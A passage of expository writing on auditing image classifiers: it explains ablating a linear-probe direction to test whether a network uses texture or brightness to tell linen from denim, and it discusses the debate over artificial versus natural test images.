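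The pathway names could also be misleading. The higher-order pathway receives ordinary pixels, so it may carry luminance signals too. In the grey version of the illusion, only luminance varies.

A tester can intervene on a trained network without retraining it. Suppose a linear probe has found a direction w in the features that distinguishes two weaves, where w has a length of 1. For each image, the tester replaces the features f with

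f′ = f − [w · (f − f̄)]w

where f̄ is the average over all images. This sets the weave signal to its average and leaves the rest of the features alone.

For an image of pale denim, b is +1 and t is −1, so the network whose output is 0.3b + 2t gives −1.7 and classifies the image as denim. If the tester removes the weave signal, the output becomes 0.3 and the classification changes to linen. The same edit has no effect on the network whose output is 3b, even though a probe can decode the weave equally well from both networks.

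In a real network, removing any direction may reduce accuracy, so the tester should compare the effect of removing the direction the probe found with that of removing a random direction of similar variance. A drop in accuracy on texture-only images but not on luminance-only images would be good evidence that the network uses the direction for texture. If accuracy doesn't change, the network may not use texture, or it may represent texture in other directions that the probe missed.

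### The dispute over artificial and natural images

Many of the images in these tests look nothing like photographs, and researchers disagree about how much they can learn from such images. Rust and Movshon (2005), whom Carvalho and Lampinen cite, argue for control because simplifying an experiment makes it easier to identify causes. Ordinary photographs that separate brightness from texture may be rare.

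Carvalho and Lampinen accept this problem but argue that simplified experiments can give results that don't hold elsewhere. They give the example of mice, which typically need about 10,000 trials over three to six weeks to reach 67% accuracy in two-choice laboratory tasks. In a maze with 63 junctions, mice learned an efficient route to water after about ten rewards. Carvalho and Lampinen say the two learning rates may not be directly comparable, but the gap is a reason for caution about Luongo and colleagues' two-choice task. However, the mice that failed that task learned quickly when only the square moved, so the two-choice format alone doesn't explain their failure.

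Brain recordings give another example. When people keep their eyes still, an early response follows about 100 milliseconds after an image appears. When they look around freely, the response is tied to the start of each eye movement, and its pattern is roughly reversed. This evidence applies only partly to an image classifier, which has no eye movements or motivation, but a classifier's results may also hold only under the conditions of the test.

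Carvalho and Lampinen also argue that a simple task often has many possible solutions. With the original contrast border, for example, three different measures gave the same answer. A model that has to explain behaviour across many varied tasks is less likely to succeed by accident.

They propose keeping artificial images and adding experiments that start from varied natural images and change one property in a controlled way, even if the results are unnatural. Their main example is images that combine one object's shape with another's texture. Photographs of linen and denim with the same mean brightness would also qualify.

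Varying the other conditions shows how widely a result holds. Suppose removing the brightness difference between the fabrics lowers a network's accuracy by 20 percentage points under shop lamps and by 2 points in daylight. A tester who used only shop photographs would report a large effect. The average drop is 11 points, but the separate figures are more informative because they show that the network's reliance on brightness depends on the lighting.

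A more basic objection is that a network's response to unfamiliar images may be weak evidence of how it normally works. Training adjusts the weights to work on photographs and doesn't determine how the network should respond to random dots or noise. FlowFormer++ could use motion well in realistic videos and fail on dots only because the dots disrupt its features. Tangemann and colleagues instead interpret the failure as a sign that such models mix motion with appearance.

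How serious this objection is depends on the claim. Failure on dots or noise is direct evidence against the claim that a network can detect motion or texture whatever the image looks like. It is much weaker evidence against a claim about which cue the network uses in photographs.

A network's success on a test is harder to dismiss than its failure, since it may fail only because the images are unfamiliar. Unfamiliar images don't always cause failure, though. The segmentation network that used motion energy found the object in dots despite never having trained on them. If a network passes the audit's luminance-only control but fails on other test images, it is less likely to be failing just because the bars look strange.

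The tester can also build a series of images that runs from photographs to noise. It might start with photographs of linen joined to denim, with equal mean luminance, then move to synthetic textures with the same statistics as the two fabrics, and end with simple contrast-modulated noise. If accuracy stays high until the noise and then drops, the network can use some of the texture in cloth but not contrast alone. Each step should use new examples, because Luongo and colleagues' mice memorised the patterns even though they also went through a gradual series.

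The most direct way to answer the objection is to find a texture signal with artificial images, then remove it while the network processes ordinary photographs. Suppose the fabric network is right on 96% of ordinary photographs and 72% of photographs with matched mean brightness. Removing the texture direction lowers these scores to 94% and 53%, while removing random directions barely changes either. This would show that the signal found with artificial images also matters for photographs of real cloth, but mainly when the network can't use brightness. The network can therefore use texture in photographs but usually doesn't need it.
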